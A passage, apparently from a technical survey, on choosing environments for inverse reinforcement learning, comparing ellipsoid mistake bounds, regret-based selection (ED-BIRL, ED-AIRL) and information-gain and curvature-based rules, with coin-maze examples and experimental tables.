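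Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that always contains the intrinsic reward. Here d is the number of unknown rewards, one for each state except the reference. The agent acts as if the centre c were correct. Let x be the occupancy vector of its policy and x* that of the person's. The agent chose x because it looked at least as good as x* under c + R. A mistake means that x* is better by more than ε under θ + R. Subtracting one inequality from the other removes R and leaves

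$$(\theta - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \epsilon$$

So θ lies on a known side of a plane through the centre, and the agent can discard the other half of the ellipsoid. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains. The new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one, so with 99 unknown rewards the volume shrinks by at least about 0.5%.

The shrinking has to stop eventually, because no cut ever removes a reward that is within ε/2 of θ in every state. Dividing the total possible shrinkage by the shrinkage per mistake gives at most

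$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes, or O(d² log(d/ε)). One factor of d arises because each cut shrinks the ellipsoid so little. The other arises because volume in d dimensions falls with the d-th power of the width, so there is a lot of volume to remove. For 99 unknown rewards and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 164,000 mistakes, whereas a learner that sets its own tasks needs seven demonstrations.

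Part of this gap comes from the ellipsoid. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem, in which a navigation service recommends routes and sees which route the user prefers. It uses the fact that any plane through the centre of gravity of a convex region cuts the region into two parts of comparable volume, whatever the dimension. By the same counting argument, an agent that acted on the centre of gravity would make only about d log(d/ε) mistakes, but the centre of gravity is harder to compute.

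No algorithm can do much better than that. Amin, Jiang and Singh prove that some sequence of tasks forces any agent to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. For each question, their adversary picks a state s and sets the task reward so that θ(s) + R(s) is equally likely to be positive or negative, which makes any agent wrong about half the time. The questions are the same as in the binary search, except that they come one state at a time and the agent has to guess each answer before seeing it.

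More recent work measures total loss instead of counting mistakes. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what the attending physician chooses. When the hidden objective and the options are scaled to length at most 1, the paper's algorithm keeps the total loss below a constant times d, however many patients arrive. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowers the expected total loss to the order of √d, which is the best possible, but there is no known way to run its algorithm efficiently.

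Cai and colleagues point out that such a learner can recommend well without ever identifying the objective. In the original coin maze, for example, an agent that copies the first demonstration never makes another mistake. A learner may therefore make few mistakes only because the tasks were alike.

The agent has identified θ to within ε only when no possible task could make it err again. If its estimate for some state is still off by more than ε, a task reward of R = −c would cancel the estimate and make every option look equally good to the agent. The agent could then choose wrongly between that state and the reference. An agent that has to wait for such a task may never get one.

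Amin, Jiang and Singh also consider an intermediate case, where the environment is fixed but the learner sets the task reward. The learner can identify θ if the available policies differ enough in how much time they spend in each state. The guaranteed error is inversely proportional to a measure of that difference. If the person has no control over which states she visits, the learner learns nothing.

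### What the guarantees take for granted

The seven-test result assumes that the person always chooses correctly. Suppose instead that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, applied to the average reward per step. She would then leave by mistake in the first test 32% of the time. After that mistake, the search would continue between −1 and 0, and even if she made no others, it would end near 0 with no sign of the error. A mistake in the fourth test is much more likely, at almost 50%, but does little harm because the true value is so close to the threshold. The final estimate would then be 0.383.

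Some methods for tasks that the learner doesn't choose tolerate expert errors better. Cai and colleagues bound the total loss by a constant times d + C, where C is the total amount by which the expert's choices fall short of the learner's recommendations. This bound requires the learner to know an upper limit on C in advance. Sakaue's tighter bound assumes that the expert is always optimal.

The results also assume that the learner sees far more than one run. In the binary-search environment, a run starts in one state and either stays there or goes straight to the reference, so it tests only that state. With 99 states to test, seven demonstrations require at least 693 runs. Amin, Jiang and Singh give a version of the ellipsoid algorithm that works with single runs. When the agent makes a bad move, the person takes over from that state, because a new run might never reach it. The agent pools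 many such corrections before each cut, and the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε², or 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

Villin and colleagues handle both noisy choices and single runs, for a fixed list of environments and an expert whose β is known. After their method has tried every environment in turn, their bound on the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of runs. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many runs, whereas with perfect answers one more test halves the error.

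The hardest assumption to meet is that the designer can build any environment. For a driver, the worst state might be a collision, and the driver would then have to choose between staying in the present situation forever and accepting, say, a 31% chance of a crash. A simulator could present that choice, but people may misjudge unfamiliar rules. Walls in a maze are much easier to arrange, but they limit the choices the designer can offer. For example, no arrangement of walls lets a mouse step from the bottom corner of the grid straight to the top.

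## Choosing the environment where the current estimate would lose most

Amin and Singh's greedy rule ranks mazes by how much of the space of candidate rewards each would remove. But some differences between candidate rewards would not affect how well a robot does, while others would send it to the wrong place. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore rank environments by how much reward a robot could lose there by not knowing what the person wants. In each round, their learner asks for a demonstration in the environment where that loss is largest.

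### Regret in the coin maze

Suppose a robot follows policy π in an environment with dynamics T, and the person's reward is R. The robot's loss is the gap between the best expected total reward available there and the total it can expect to collect:

$$\ell_R(T, \pi) = V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}$$

The learner doesn't know R, so it averages the loss over its posterior. This average is the Bayesian regret of π in T. A bad enough policy has high regret almost anywhere, so the learner considers only the policy with the lowest regret in each environment. It then picks the environment where even that policy does badly:

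$$\max_{T}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues call this the maximin Bayesian regret objective. As in Lazzati and Metelli's average-case method, the policy with the lowest regret is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean R̄. The regret of an environment is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T}\big] - V^*_{\bar R,T}$$

The first term is the average reward a robot would earn if it knew the reward function, and the second is the average it would earn by planning for the mean reward.

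If R1 (the coin) and R2 (the exit) each have probability 0.5 in the coin maze, the mean reward is 0.5 for each, ignoring discounting for now.

| Environment | Robot that knows the reward | Robot that plans for the mean | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the exit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin and exit apart, run ends at the first one reached | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin and exit both walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

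The rule picks the second maze. The loss has to be relative to what is attainable, because a rule based only on where the robot earns least would pick the walled-off maze. Nobody could earn anything there, and the learner would learn nothing about R1 and R2 from a run.

Suppose the learner already assigns a probability of 0.9 to R1 and 0.1 to R2. The robot heads for the coin and is wrong one time in ten, so the regret of the second maze falls to 0.1. If another maze would separate two rewards that are still in serious doubt, the rule selects that maze instead.

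With discounting, the regret also depends on how far away the goals are. In a conference talk, Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two possible goals, to which the learner assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In one maze, a single policy is best for both goals, so the regret is zero. In the other, the robot goes to the more likely goal and misses the less likely one, which is 12 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the regret in this second maze is 0.3 × 0.9¹², or about 0.085 (the slide shows 0.06, which doesn't match its formula), so the rule selects it.

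The rule can also use distances to separate R1 from R3, the reward that gives 1 for the coin and 0.6 for the exit. Suppose the two are equally likely and the discount factor is again 0.9. When the coin and the exit are equally far away, the coin is the better choice under both rewards, so the regret is zero. With the coin 11 steps away and the exit 4, a robot that plans for the mean reward still goes to the coin, although the exit is better under R3, and the regret is 0.04. Moving the coin out to 15 steps raises the regret to 0.094, because the robot loses more reward under R3 by going to the coin. At 16 steps the robot switches to the exit, and the regret starts to fall. Among mazes with the exit 4 steps away, the rule therefore picks the one with the coin at 15.

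Positive regret means that no single policy is optimal for every candidate, so seeing the whole policy of a person who always acts optimally will rule out at least one candidate. A single run from a person who makes mistakes may not rule out any, and the objective ignores how noisy her choices will be. Regret measures how much reward could be lost in an environment, whereas information-based rules measure how much a demonstration there should reduce uncertainty. Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret because a learner that only reduces uncertainty may use demonstrations on states that no good policy visits.

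### What zero regret guarantees

If the regret is zero in every environment on the designer's list, planning for the posterior mean gives an optimal policy in all of them. A loss can't be negative, so an average loss of zero means the loss is zero under every reward with positive probability. The intended reward is one of these, so the policy is optimal under it.

That last step works only if the posterior gives the intended reward some probability. If the person is following the light and no candidate reward mentions light, the regret can fall to almost zero while the robot confidently goes for the coin.

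A similar argument covers small regrets. Suppose the intended reward has posterior probability p, and the regret is at most ε in every environment on the list. The intended reward alone contributes p times its loss to the average, so the robot loses at most ε/p in any of these environments. When the person is Boltzmann-rational, the regret never reaches zero, so a designer would have to stop at some threshold. With β = 2, for example, the regret of the separated maze falls from 0.5 to 0.12 after one run to the coin, 0.018 after two and 0.0025 after three.

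Zero regret also doesn't mean that the learner has identified the reward, because the guarantee covers only the environments on the list. If the original coin maze is the only one on the list, the regret is zero before anyone has walked it.

### From the posterior to the next maze

ED-BIRL (environment design for Bayesian IRL) applies the rule to small environments. It begins each round by sampling reward functions from the posterior, or from the prior in the first round. The sampler takes a random walk through the space of rewards and spends more time on those that explain the demonstrations well. It can also infer β, so the person's reliability doesn't have to be known in advance.

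The learner then treats the sampled rewards as equally likely and computes their mean. For each environment, it finds the best value under each sampled reward and under the mean, then takes the difference. The person acts in the environment with the largest difference, and her run adds another factor to the posterior. After the last round, the algorithm returns the posterior.

When the designer can combine many small changes, there are too many environments to check one by one. With 50 states and 15 possible versions of each, there are about 10⁵⁹. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead use a form of value iteration, the standard method that computes the value of each state from the values of its successors. In each state, the algorithm picks the version with the largest gap between the best next value averaged over the sampled rewards and the best next value under the mean reward. It updates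 all the values and repeats until they settle. The result approximates the environment with the highest regret.

### Three goals and the lava

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-BIRL on a grid with three goal squares worth 1 and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could place obstacles to form mazes but couldn't move the goals or the lava, and it received two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava, while a learner limited to one maze found only the goal in the top right corner.

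A third learner used domain randomisation, placing an obstacle on each square with probability 0.3. It also missed some of the goals after three mazes. Some of its mazes cut the expert off from every goal, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. The learner still did not find all three goals when Kleine Buening and colleagues repeated the test on another layout, with eight random mazes and no obstacles near the start. The expert's best route kept leading to the top right corner. ED-BIRL instead built mazes that forced the expert towards a goal missing from the current estimate.

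In a second layout, described in an earlier version of the paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues used vertical strips of lava that made it hard to steer the expert to the right-hand side of the grid. ED-BIRL again found all the goals in three rounds, but its estimates for the lower lava were imprecise. Those squares also affected performance less, so the rule was unlikely to choose a maze to test them.

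The maze results only illustrate a few runs. To measure average performance, Kleine Buening and colleagues used randomly generated environments with 50 states and 4 actions, and tested the learned rewards on 500 environments that the expert had never acted in. Over ten rounds with one demonstration each, ED-BIRL lost less than either random selection or a fixed environment, on average over five generated problems. It even did slightly better than the fixed-environment learner when both were tested in that fixed environment.

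Villin and colleagues found that whether an unsolvable maze is informative depends on what the learner already knows. Kleine Buening and colleagues had earlier written that such mazes yield no information. In Villin and colleagues' mazes, any square might carry a reward, and an expert who could reach no goal wandered at random, which showed that the squares within reach were all worth the same. Their information-based rule often chose such mazes. In the coin maze, where R1 and R2 are the only candidates, the learner already knows that the corridors are worth nothing, so it learns nothing when both items are walled off.

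### An ensemble in place of the posterior

Sampling from the posterior is too slow for simulated robot tasks, so Kleine Buening and colleagues built ED-AIRL for them. It is based on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the expert and a discriminator network to distinguish the policy's actions from the expert's. The discriminator contains an estimate of the reward, which AIRL returns at the end.

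To learn from several environments, the extended method trains one policy πᵢ and one discriminator Dᵢ for each environment i. All the discriminators share a single reward estimate g:

$$D_i(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f_i(s,s')}{\exp f_i(s,s') + \pi_i(a \mid s)}, \qquad f_i(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s)$$

The terms in hᵢ have the form of potential shaping. They can absorb the part of the explanation specific to environment i, so that g keeps what the environments have in common. The shared reward depends only on the state because the same action can have different effects under different dynamics.

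AIRL gives a single best guess and no posterior, so ED-AIRL has to improvise one. After k rounds it has k separate estimates, R₁ to R_k, each from the demonstrations in one environment. It also has a joint estimate from all the demonstrations together. It treats the separate estimates as equally likely candidates and picks the environment that maximises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[V^*_{R_i,T} - V^{\hat\pi}_{R_i,T}\big]$$

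where π̂ is the policy that is optimal for the joint estimate in T. The learner first rescales the estimates to a common range, since a reward with larger numbers would otherwise dominate the sum.

This ensemble is a weak substitute for a posterior. The zero-regret guarantee requires the intended reward to be among the candidates, and every member of the ensemble may be wrong. The problem is worst at the start. After one round in the original coin maze, AIRL might return a reward for the coin. The ensemble would then contain no reward for the exit, so the learner might not choose an environment that separates the coin from the exit. With only one environment observed, the separate and joint estimates come from the same demonstrations, so they can disagree only because of the training process. ED-AIRL uses this disagreement to choose its second environment.

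### Results on simulated robots

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-AIRL on a continuous maze, in which the agent collects several targets in any order, and on robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. They changed the maze by adding walls and the robots by altering gravity and body features. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 held-out ones for testing.

Every method used 50 demonstrations. ED-AIRL spread them over 10 chosen environments in the maze and 5 in the robot tasks. DR-AIRL was the same method with randomly drawn environments. Plain AIRL and two imitation methods used demonstrations only from the unmodified base environment. The imitation methods were behavioural cloning, which predicts the expert's action in each state, and GAIL, which trains a policy against a discriminator. At test time, the three AIRL methods used their learned rewards to train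 a new policy in each held-out environment, while the imitation methods reused their existing policies.

The table gives average scores on the held-out environments, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Task | ED-AIRL | DR-AIRL | AIRL | GAIL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 17 ± 1 | 22 ± 0 |
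| Hopper (one leg) | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 34 ± 1 | −6 or 27 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 110 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |
| Ant (four legs) | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 | 75 ± 4 | 69 ± 1 |

For behavioural cloning on Hopper, the main text gives −6 and the appendix gives 27. The Ant results appear only in the appendix.

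Choosing environments had no consistent advantage over drawing them at random. ED-AIRL, which chooses them, scored 18 points higher than DR-AIRL, which draws them at random, in the continuous maze and 16 points higher on Swimmer, but the standard errors of those differences are about 12 and 13. DR-AIRL was slightly ahead on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The evidence for using several environments is stronger, since ED-AIRL beat plain AIRL on all five tasks, though both methods did worse than a random policy on Ant.

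In the continuous maze, the expert collected the targets in the order right, middle, left, and plain AIRL mistakenly learned to reward that order. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, the learned reward penalised the agent for collecting the others. ED-AIRL's reward favoured no particular order. Extra demonstrations in the base maze barely helped AIRL, whereas ED-AIRL improved until it had about 25 demonstrations and then levelled off at around 65% of expert performance on the demonstration mazes. ED-AIRL also consistently avoided mazes that resembled the base maze or were uninformative, including one where the agent couldn't move.

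The imitation methods easily did best on Swimmer, where a policy copied from the base environment kept working when gravity and the body changed, so a learned reward had little to add. Their scores above 100 suggest that the experts for the altered environments were not optimal. On Ant, AIRL was already known to fail with the default settings. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept those settings to see whether more environments would help, but they did not.

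No people gave demonstrations, although the paper refers to a human expert. In the lava maze, the expert was a Boltzmann-rational policy computed from the true reward, and the learner assumed this same model of behaviour. In the control tasks, the experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works with people, who may misread an unfamiliar maze or make mistakes that the Boltzmann model does not predict.

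### Separating the rule from the inference

Kleine Buening and colleagues report that AIRL and similar methods were unstable in their experiments. They averaged the reward over the last ten training rounds to smooth it, and found that several demonstrations per environment helped. Instability makes ED-AIRL's final reward less reliable. It also distorts the choice of environments, because differences between estimates that come only from training noise look like real disagreement about what the expert wants. The control results therefore can't show whether the regret rule or the inference is responsible when ED-AIRL fails to beat random selection.

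Villin and colleagues compared the regret rule with other selection rules in environments small enough to solve exactly, with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert and chose among ten environments. A round-robin baseline used the ten in turn. The table shows the largest loss in any of 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

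| How the ten environments differ | Regret rule | Round-robin | One fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about equally different | 3.32 | 3.15 | 18.18 |
| Some redundant, some very different | 16.52 | 19.59 | 24.36 |

When the environments were about equally different from each other, round-robin selection worked slightly better than the regret rule. When they differed unevenly, the regret rule did better because round-robin kept returning to environments that offered little new information. The best information-based rule beat both, with losses of 2.86 and 12.63. A designer with a small and varied set of environments may therefore gain nothing from calculating regret.

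### What each choice costs to compute

For every environment it considers, ED-AIRL trains one policy for the joint estimate and one for each separate estimate. The number of estimates grows by one each round, so a search over |𝒯| environments takes on the order of |𝒯|m² training runs across m rounds.

To keep this manageable, Kleine Buening and colleagues compared only a random subset of the environments in each round, 5 of the 20 for the robots and 10 of the 20 for the maze. Choosing the environments then took 70 training runs for five rounds on a robot task and 540 for ten rounds in the maze. A five-round MuJoCo experiment took between half a day and a full day on one machine. The random subsets also made ED-AIRL's choices partly random, which may have narrowed its lead over DR-AIRL. Using subsets also lets a designer build a few new environments each round instead of preparing the whole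 set in advance.

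## Choosing the environment that promises most information

The regret rule ignores how reliably the person chooses, so it may pick a maze where a single demonstration reveals very little about the reward. Another rule ranks environments by how much one more demonstration should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a reason to avoid such rules, since some uncertainty does not affect what a robot should do. Later methods still measure information but try to focus on uncertainty that affects the robot's decisions.

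### Counting bits in the coin maze

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the candidate rewards have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain one has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain (EIG) of an environment is the average drop in this entropy after one demonstration there. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute it by comparing the probability of a run τ under one reward with its probability averaged over all of them:

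$$\mathrm{EIG}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid R,T}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(\tau \mid R, T)}{P(\tau \mid T)}\right]$$

In the coin maze, let R1 (the coin) and R2 (the exit) be equally likely, with β = 2. When the coin and the exit are apart, one run leaves the learner 88% sure of one reward or the other. This reduces the entropy of its belief from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.47 bits. When the coin lies on the exit, each run is as probable under R1 as under R2, so the gain is zero.

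The gain depends on the person's reliability. It falls to 0.16 bits with β = 1 and rises to 0.94 with β = 5, while the regret of the same maze is 0.5 at all three values of β. The gain also shrinks as the learner becomes more certain. At β = 2 and a belief of 0.9 in R1, one more run has an expected gain of only 0.19 bits.

Amin and Singh ranked mazes by the volume of reward functions that a demonstration was certain to rule out. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, no demonstration rules out a reward function with certainty, so this measure would be zero for every maze. Information gain works with noisy choices because it averages over the demonstrations that the learner expects to see.

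With many candidate rewards, the learner has to estimate this average. Bajgar and colleagues sample rewards from the posterior, simulate a few runs under each, and average the logarithm above. They reached the same accuracy with about half as many simulated runs when they devoted most of them to the most promising options.

### When information and regret disagree

Some of those bits may be useless to a robot. Suppose a learner is 95% sure of R1 and knows the person dislikes puddles, but the penalty for stepping in one is equally likely to be 0.25 or 2. The learner can choose between two mazes, and β is again 2.

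| Maze | Information gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and exit apart, no puddle | 0.10 bits | 0.05 |
| Coin at the exit, with a wet path and an equally long dry one | 0.17 bits | 0 |

The information rule picks the second maze. The person takes the wet path 38% of the time if the penalty is 0.25 and 2% of the time if it is 2, so her choice is evidence about the penalty. But a robot should take the dry path with either penalty. The penalty would change the robot's best path only if some maze on the list offered a shortcut through the puddle, and then the regret in that maze could be positive.

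*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by seeking information about the robot's mistakes instead of the reward. The goal is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ it loses at most ε. The paper's PAC-EIG rule compares the robot's current choice in every state with each alternative action, which may be no better, better by less than (1 − γ)ε, or better by at least that much. Losses below (1 − γ)ε at every step add up to less than ε, so the policy meets the standard if no alternative is better by (1 − γ)ε or more. The rule picks the demonstration that should reveal most about which of the three cases holds for each alternative. In the puddle maze, the dry path is the better choice under either penalty, so the information gain by this measure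 is zero.

Bajgar and colleagues tested a version that gives more weight to states the robot would visit often. On a 10 × 10 grid where runs could start on only two squares, this version ended with lower regret than the rule that seeks information about the reward. On an 8 × 8 grid where runs could start anywhere, the reward rule and the mistake rule did about equally well. The two goals seem to diverge mainly when much of the environment is irrelevant to the task.

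Bajgar and colleagues also give a bound on the number of demonstrations PAC-EIG needs, which they present as the first for active IRL with an imperfect expert. As long as the policy falls short of the standard, some state has a real chance of a serious mistake, and a demonstration there yields at least a minimum amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so this can happen only a limited number of times. The bound is very loose. For 100 squares, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 9 trillion demonstrations, whereas in the 10 × 10 test the weighted rule met the standard for the same ε and δ within 50 demonstrations of one action each.

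### Unpredictable behaviour can be uninformative

The expected information gain is also a difference between two entropies:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(T) = H(\tau \mid T) - \mathbb{E}_R\big[H(\tau \mid R, T)\big]$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the run is for the learner, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be for someone who knew the reward. In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm that generates new environments, and they report that it finds informative ones efficiently. Villin and colleagues describe the algorithm's objective as maximising the entropy of behaviour, which corresponds to the first term. If the person always takes one best route, the second term is zero, so maximising entropy also maximises information. But a noisy person may be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to what she wants.

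In 2023, Kweon and colleagues proposed a rule that adds up the entropy of the actions along a run and requests demonstrations where the total is highest. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid on which this rule fails badly. One square is a jail that nobody can leave, so all five actions there are equally good, and a Boltzmann-rational person picks among them at random. Each step in the jail has an entropy of 2.32 bits but reveals nothing about the reward. The rule requested every demonstration from the jail. Both information-gain rules reached an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions of the grid.

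Choosing the state where the person's policy is most uncertain can also mislead a learner. In another of their examples, one state has an action worth 5 or 7 and an alternative worth 1. In a second state, two actions are each worth 2 or 3, probably 3, so either could be better. An older rule by Lopes and colleagues picks the first state because the two possible rewards there imply different action probabilities. With β = 2, however, the person would take the better action more than 99.9% of the time in either case. The expected information from observing one action there is about 0.00015 bits, compared with 0.085 bits in the second state.

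### Choosing a starting point or choosing the dynamics

In their experiments, Bajgar and colleagues kept the dynamics fixed and chose only where the person starts, although they note in their first paper that the same formula can rank dynamics. They also found that a whole run was more useful than a single action, but less useful than the same number of actions chosen separately. In driving, however, a person may find it easier to drive for a while in a simulator than to label dozens of unrelated moments.

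The difference also affects rules based on regret. In an example from the PAC paper, a first decision worth plus or minus 2 leads to a second worth plus or minus 10, and the robot doesn't know which action is good in either. With γ = 0.9, the possible loss is larger from the first state because it includes the loss from the second, so a robot that asks about the state with the largest possible loss will ask about the first. The answer reduces the expected loss only from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas an answer about the second state would reduce it to 1. A whole run from the first state would avoid the problem because it passes through both states.

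Sometimes the designer can change the starting point instead of the environment. In the coin maze, starting 11 steps from the coin and 4 from the exit separates R1 from R3 (which gives 1 for the coin and 0.6 for the exit) as well as moving the coin does. But if the coin is on the exit, no starting square separates R1 from R2.

The two-room building has the same limit. When the door works, someone who likes room B and someone who likes pressing the button for B both press it 71% of the time, whichever room they start in, so the expected information gain is zero. With the door locked, the person who likes room B presses the button 50% of the time, while the person who likes pressing it still does so 71% of the time. The expected information gain from the first press is then only 0.03 bits, so the learner would need to see many presses.

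### Curvature as a measure of information

Villin and colleagues choose among dynamics from a fixed list. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being on the coin's square, and the learner has to find the weights θ. Their expert maximises this reward plus a bonus for varied choices, as in the identifiability results, with a known β. Let V*_T(θ) be the highest total she can expect under dynamics T. Its first derivative gives how often she would meet each feature, and its second derivative gives how quickly those frequencies change as the weights change:

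$$K_T(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta\, V^*_T(\theta)$$

They measure information with this matrix, the curvature of the value function. If a change in the weights would not alter the expert's behaviour, the curvature in that direction is zero, and demonstrations under T will never reveal the change. If the curvature is high, a few demonstrations are enough to reveal it.

For the separated coin maze, we can again treat a run as one choice, with probability p of going to the coin. If the coin's weight changes in proportion to a and the exit's in proportion to b, the curvature is

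$$\beta\, p(1-p)(a-b)^2$$

It is zero when a = b, because the same bonus for both items leaves the choice unchanged. When only the coin's weight changes and β = 2, it is 0.5 for a person who values the two items equally and 0.21 for a person with R1. A person's choice reveals most when she values the options equally. How much information an environment gives therefore depends on the weights the learner is trying to find.

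### A warm-up and then an active choice

For this reason, Villin and colleagues begin with a warm-up that needs no estimate of the weights. The learner works through the list in turn, always picking the environment it has used least. It then fits the weights to the demonstrations and uses them to estimate the curvature of every environment. Let K be the sum of the curvature matrices for all the rounds so far. The active rule picks the environment with the largest

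$$g(T) = \max_{v}\ \frac{v^\top K_T\, v}{v^\top K\, v}$$

where v ranges over the directions that the list can reveal. For each direction, the ratio compares what one more round would add with what the learner already has. Imagine that earlier runs have supplied 10 units of information about the coin versus the exit but only 0.5 about lighting. Another separated maze would add 0.5 units about the coin, for a ratio of 0.05. A maze with a lit passage and a dark one would add just 0.2 units about lighting, but its ratio is 0.4, so the rule picks it.

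This formula depends only on the direction with the highest ratio. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues used the log-determinant, a variant that includes all directions. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian, half the log-determinant is the expected information gain in nats. The variant is therefore close to the rule of Bajgar and colleagues, but it needs one best estimate of the weights rather than samples from a posterior.

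The active rule also needs much less computation than the regret rule because it reuses the policies that the learner computed while fitting the weights. The regret rule requires solving new planning problems for every candidate environment. When nobody can change the environment between demonstrations, the learner can choose the whole sequence of environments in advance by setting all the weights to zero.

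### What the guarantee covers

After the warm-up, and with N demonstrations in total, the largest loss in any environment on the list is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N}$$

if we ignore logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the list can reveal, and d_⋆ reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. When the dynamics have no randomness, d_⋆ equals d_U/β, so with twice as many directions the learner needs about four times as many demonstrations.

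The number of environments does not appear in this bound, although a longer list makes the warm-up longer. For round-robin selection, the best bound Villin and colleagues can guarantee has the number of environments in place of d_U. If 99 of 100 mazes are redundant, a learner that takes them in turn gets only one demonstration in a hundred from the useful one. The active rule has the better guarantee only when the list has more environments than directions to learn.

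The warm-up that the proof requires is far too long for practical use. The information it must collect grows with the fourth power of run length. For ten-step runs, 20 directions, β = 1, features of length at most 1 and 90% confidence, the formula gives more than four million rounds. Villin and colleagues call the requirement conservative and set the warm-up to a third of the budget in their experiments. A learner that skipped the warm-up did even better, possibly because the active rule starts with environments that reveal untested directions anyway. The theorem therefore does not explain the experimental results.

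For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations do not reduce. This bias depends on how much good behaviour in that environment is determined by reward directions that no listed environment reveals. If the list holds only the locked door and the random draw, for example, the bias remains however well the active rule divides the demonstrations between them. Only a better list removes it, so the designer needs to choose what to vary before applying any selection rule.

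### Ten environments and a hundred mazes

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on lists of ten random environments. When all ten revealed the same part of the reward, all the methods, including plain imitation, did about equally well. When the environments differed from one another by about the same amount, the active rule chose them almost in rotation. When some differed more than others, it mostly chose environments whose rewards transferred well to the others and the one least like the rest.

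The table shows the largest loss in 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Equally different list | Unevenly different list |
|---|---|---|
| Active rule from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active rule | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Regret rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME (imitation across several environments) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

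The active rule gained little over round-robin on the equally different lists. On the uneven lists, its loss was about a quarter lower than the regret rule's and about a third lower than round-robin's. Round-robin used all ten environments but did barely better on these lists than copying the expert's actions from a single environment.

The second test used 100 mazes of 49 squares with randomly placed walls. Each maze had the same three goals, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Without a warm-up, the active learner needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100. By then it had seen at most a fifth of the mazes, while round-robin had visited every maze once. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. This comparison measures the loss on the same 100 mazes the learner chose from, so it does not test transfer to new ones.

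The results depend on favourable conditions. The environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the rewards were linear in features that the learner knew. The demonstrations came from simulated experts whose behaviour matched the learner's model, including its value of β. Villin and colleagues extend their proofs to learners that assume the wrong β, which adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model. They leave continuous environments and rewards learned by neural networks to future work.

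### Mazes with no way to the goal

The active rule often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal, because her random wandering showed that all the squares within reach were worth the same. The regret rule, by contrast, generally picks environments the expert can solve, because regret is close to zero in degenerate ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues counted this as an advantage.

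A maze can be informative even when its regret is zero. One example is a closed corridor with one square on the left and one on the right. Under one candidate reward, both squares are worth 0. Under an equally likely one, the left square is worth 1. With β = 2, observing a single choice gives an expected 0.13 bits, but the regret is zero because a robot that goes left loses nothing under either candidate. This is the puddle problem again, except that here the knowledge may well be useful elsewhere, because in an open maze the left square could compete with the coin.

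An unsolvable maze may be a good place to learn about many squares at once. An expert in a solvable maze heads for a goal and passes through few squares, whereas one who wanders in an unsolvable maze may pass through most of the squares within reach. The best choice also depends on the number of rounds available. Kleine Buening and colleagues had only three rounds in their lava maze, so ruling out empty squares could use up a demonstration needed to find a goal. Villin and colleagues had 100 rounds, and their learner did well while often choosing unsolvable mazes, though how often it chose them does not show how much they contributed.

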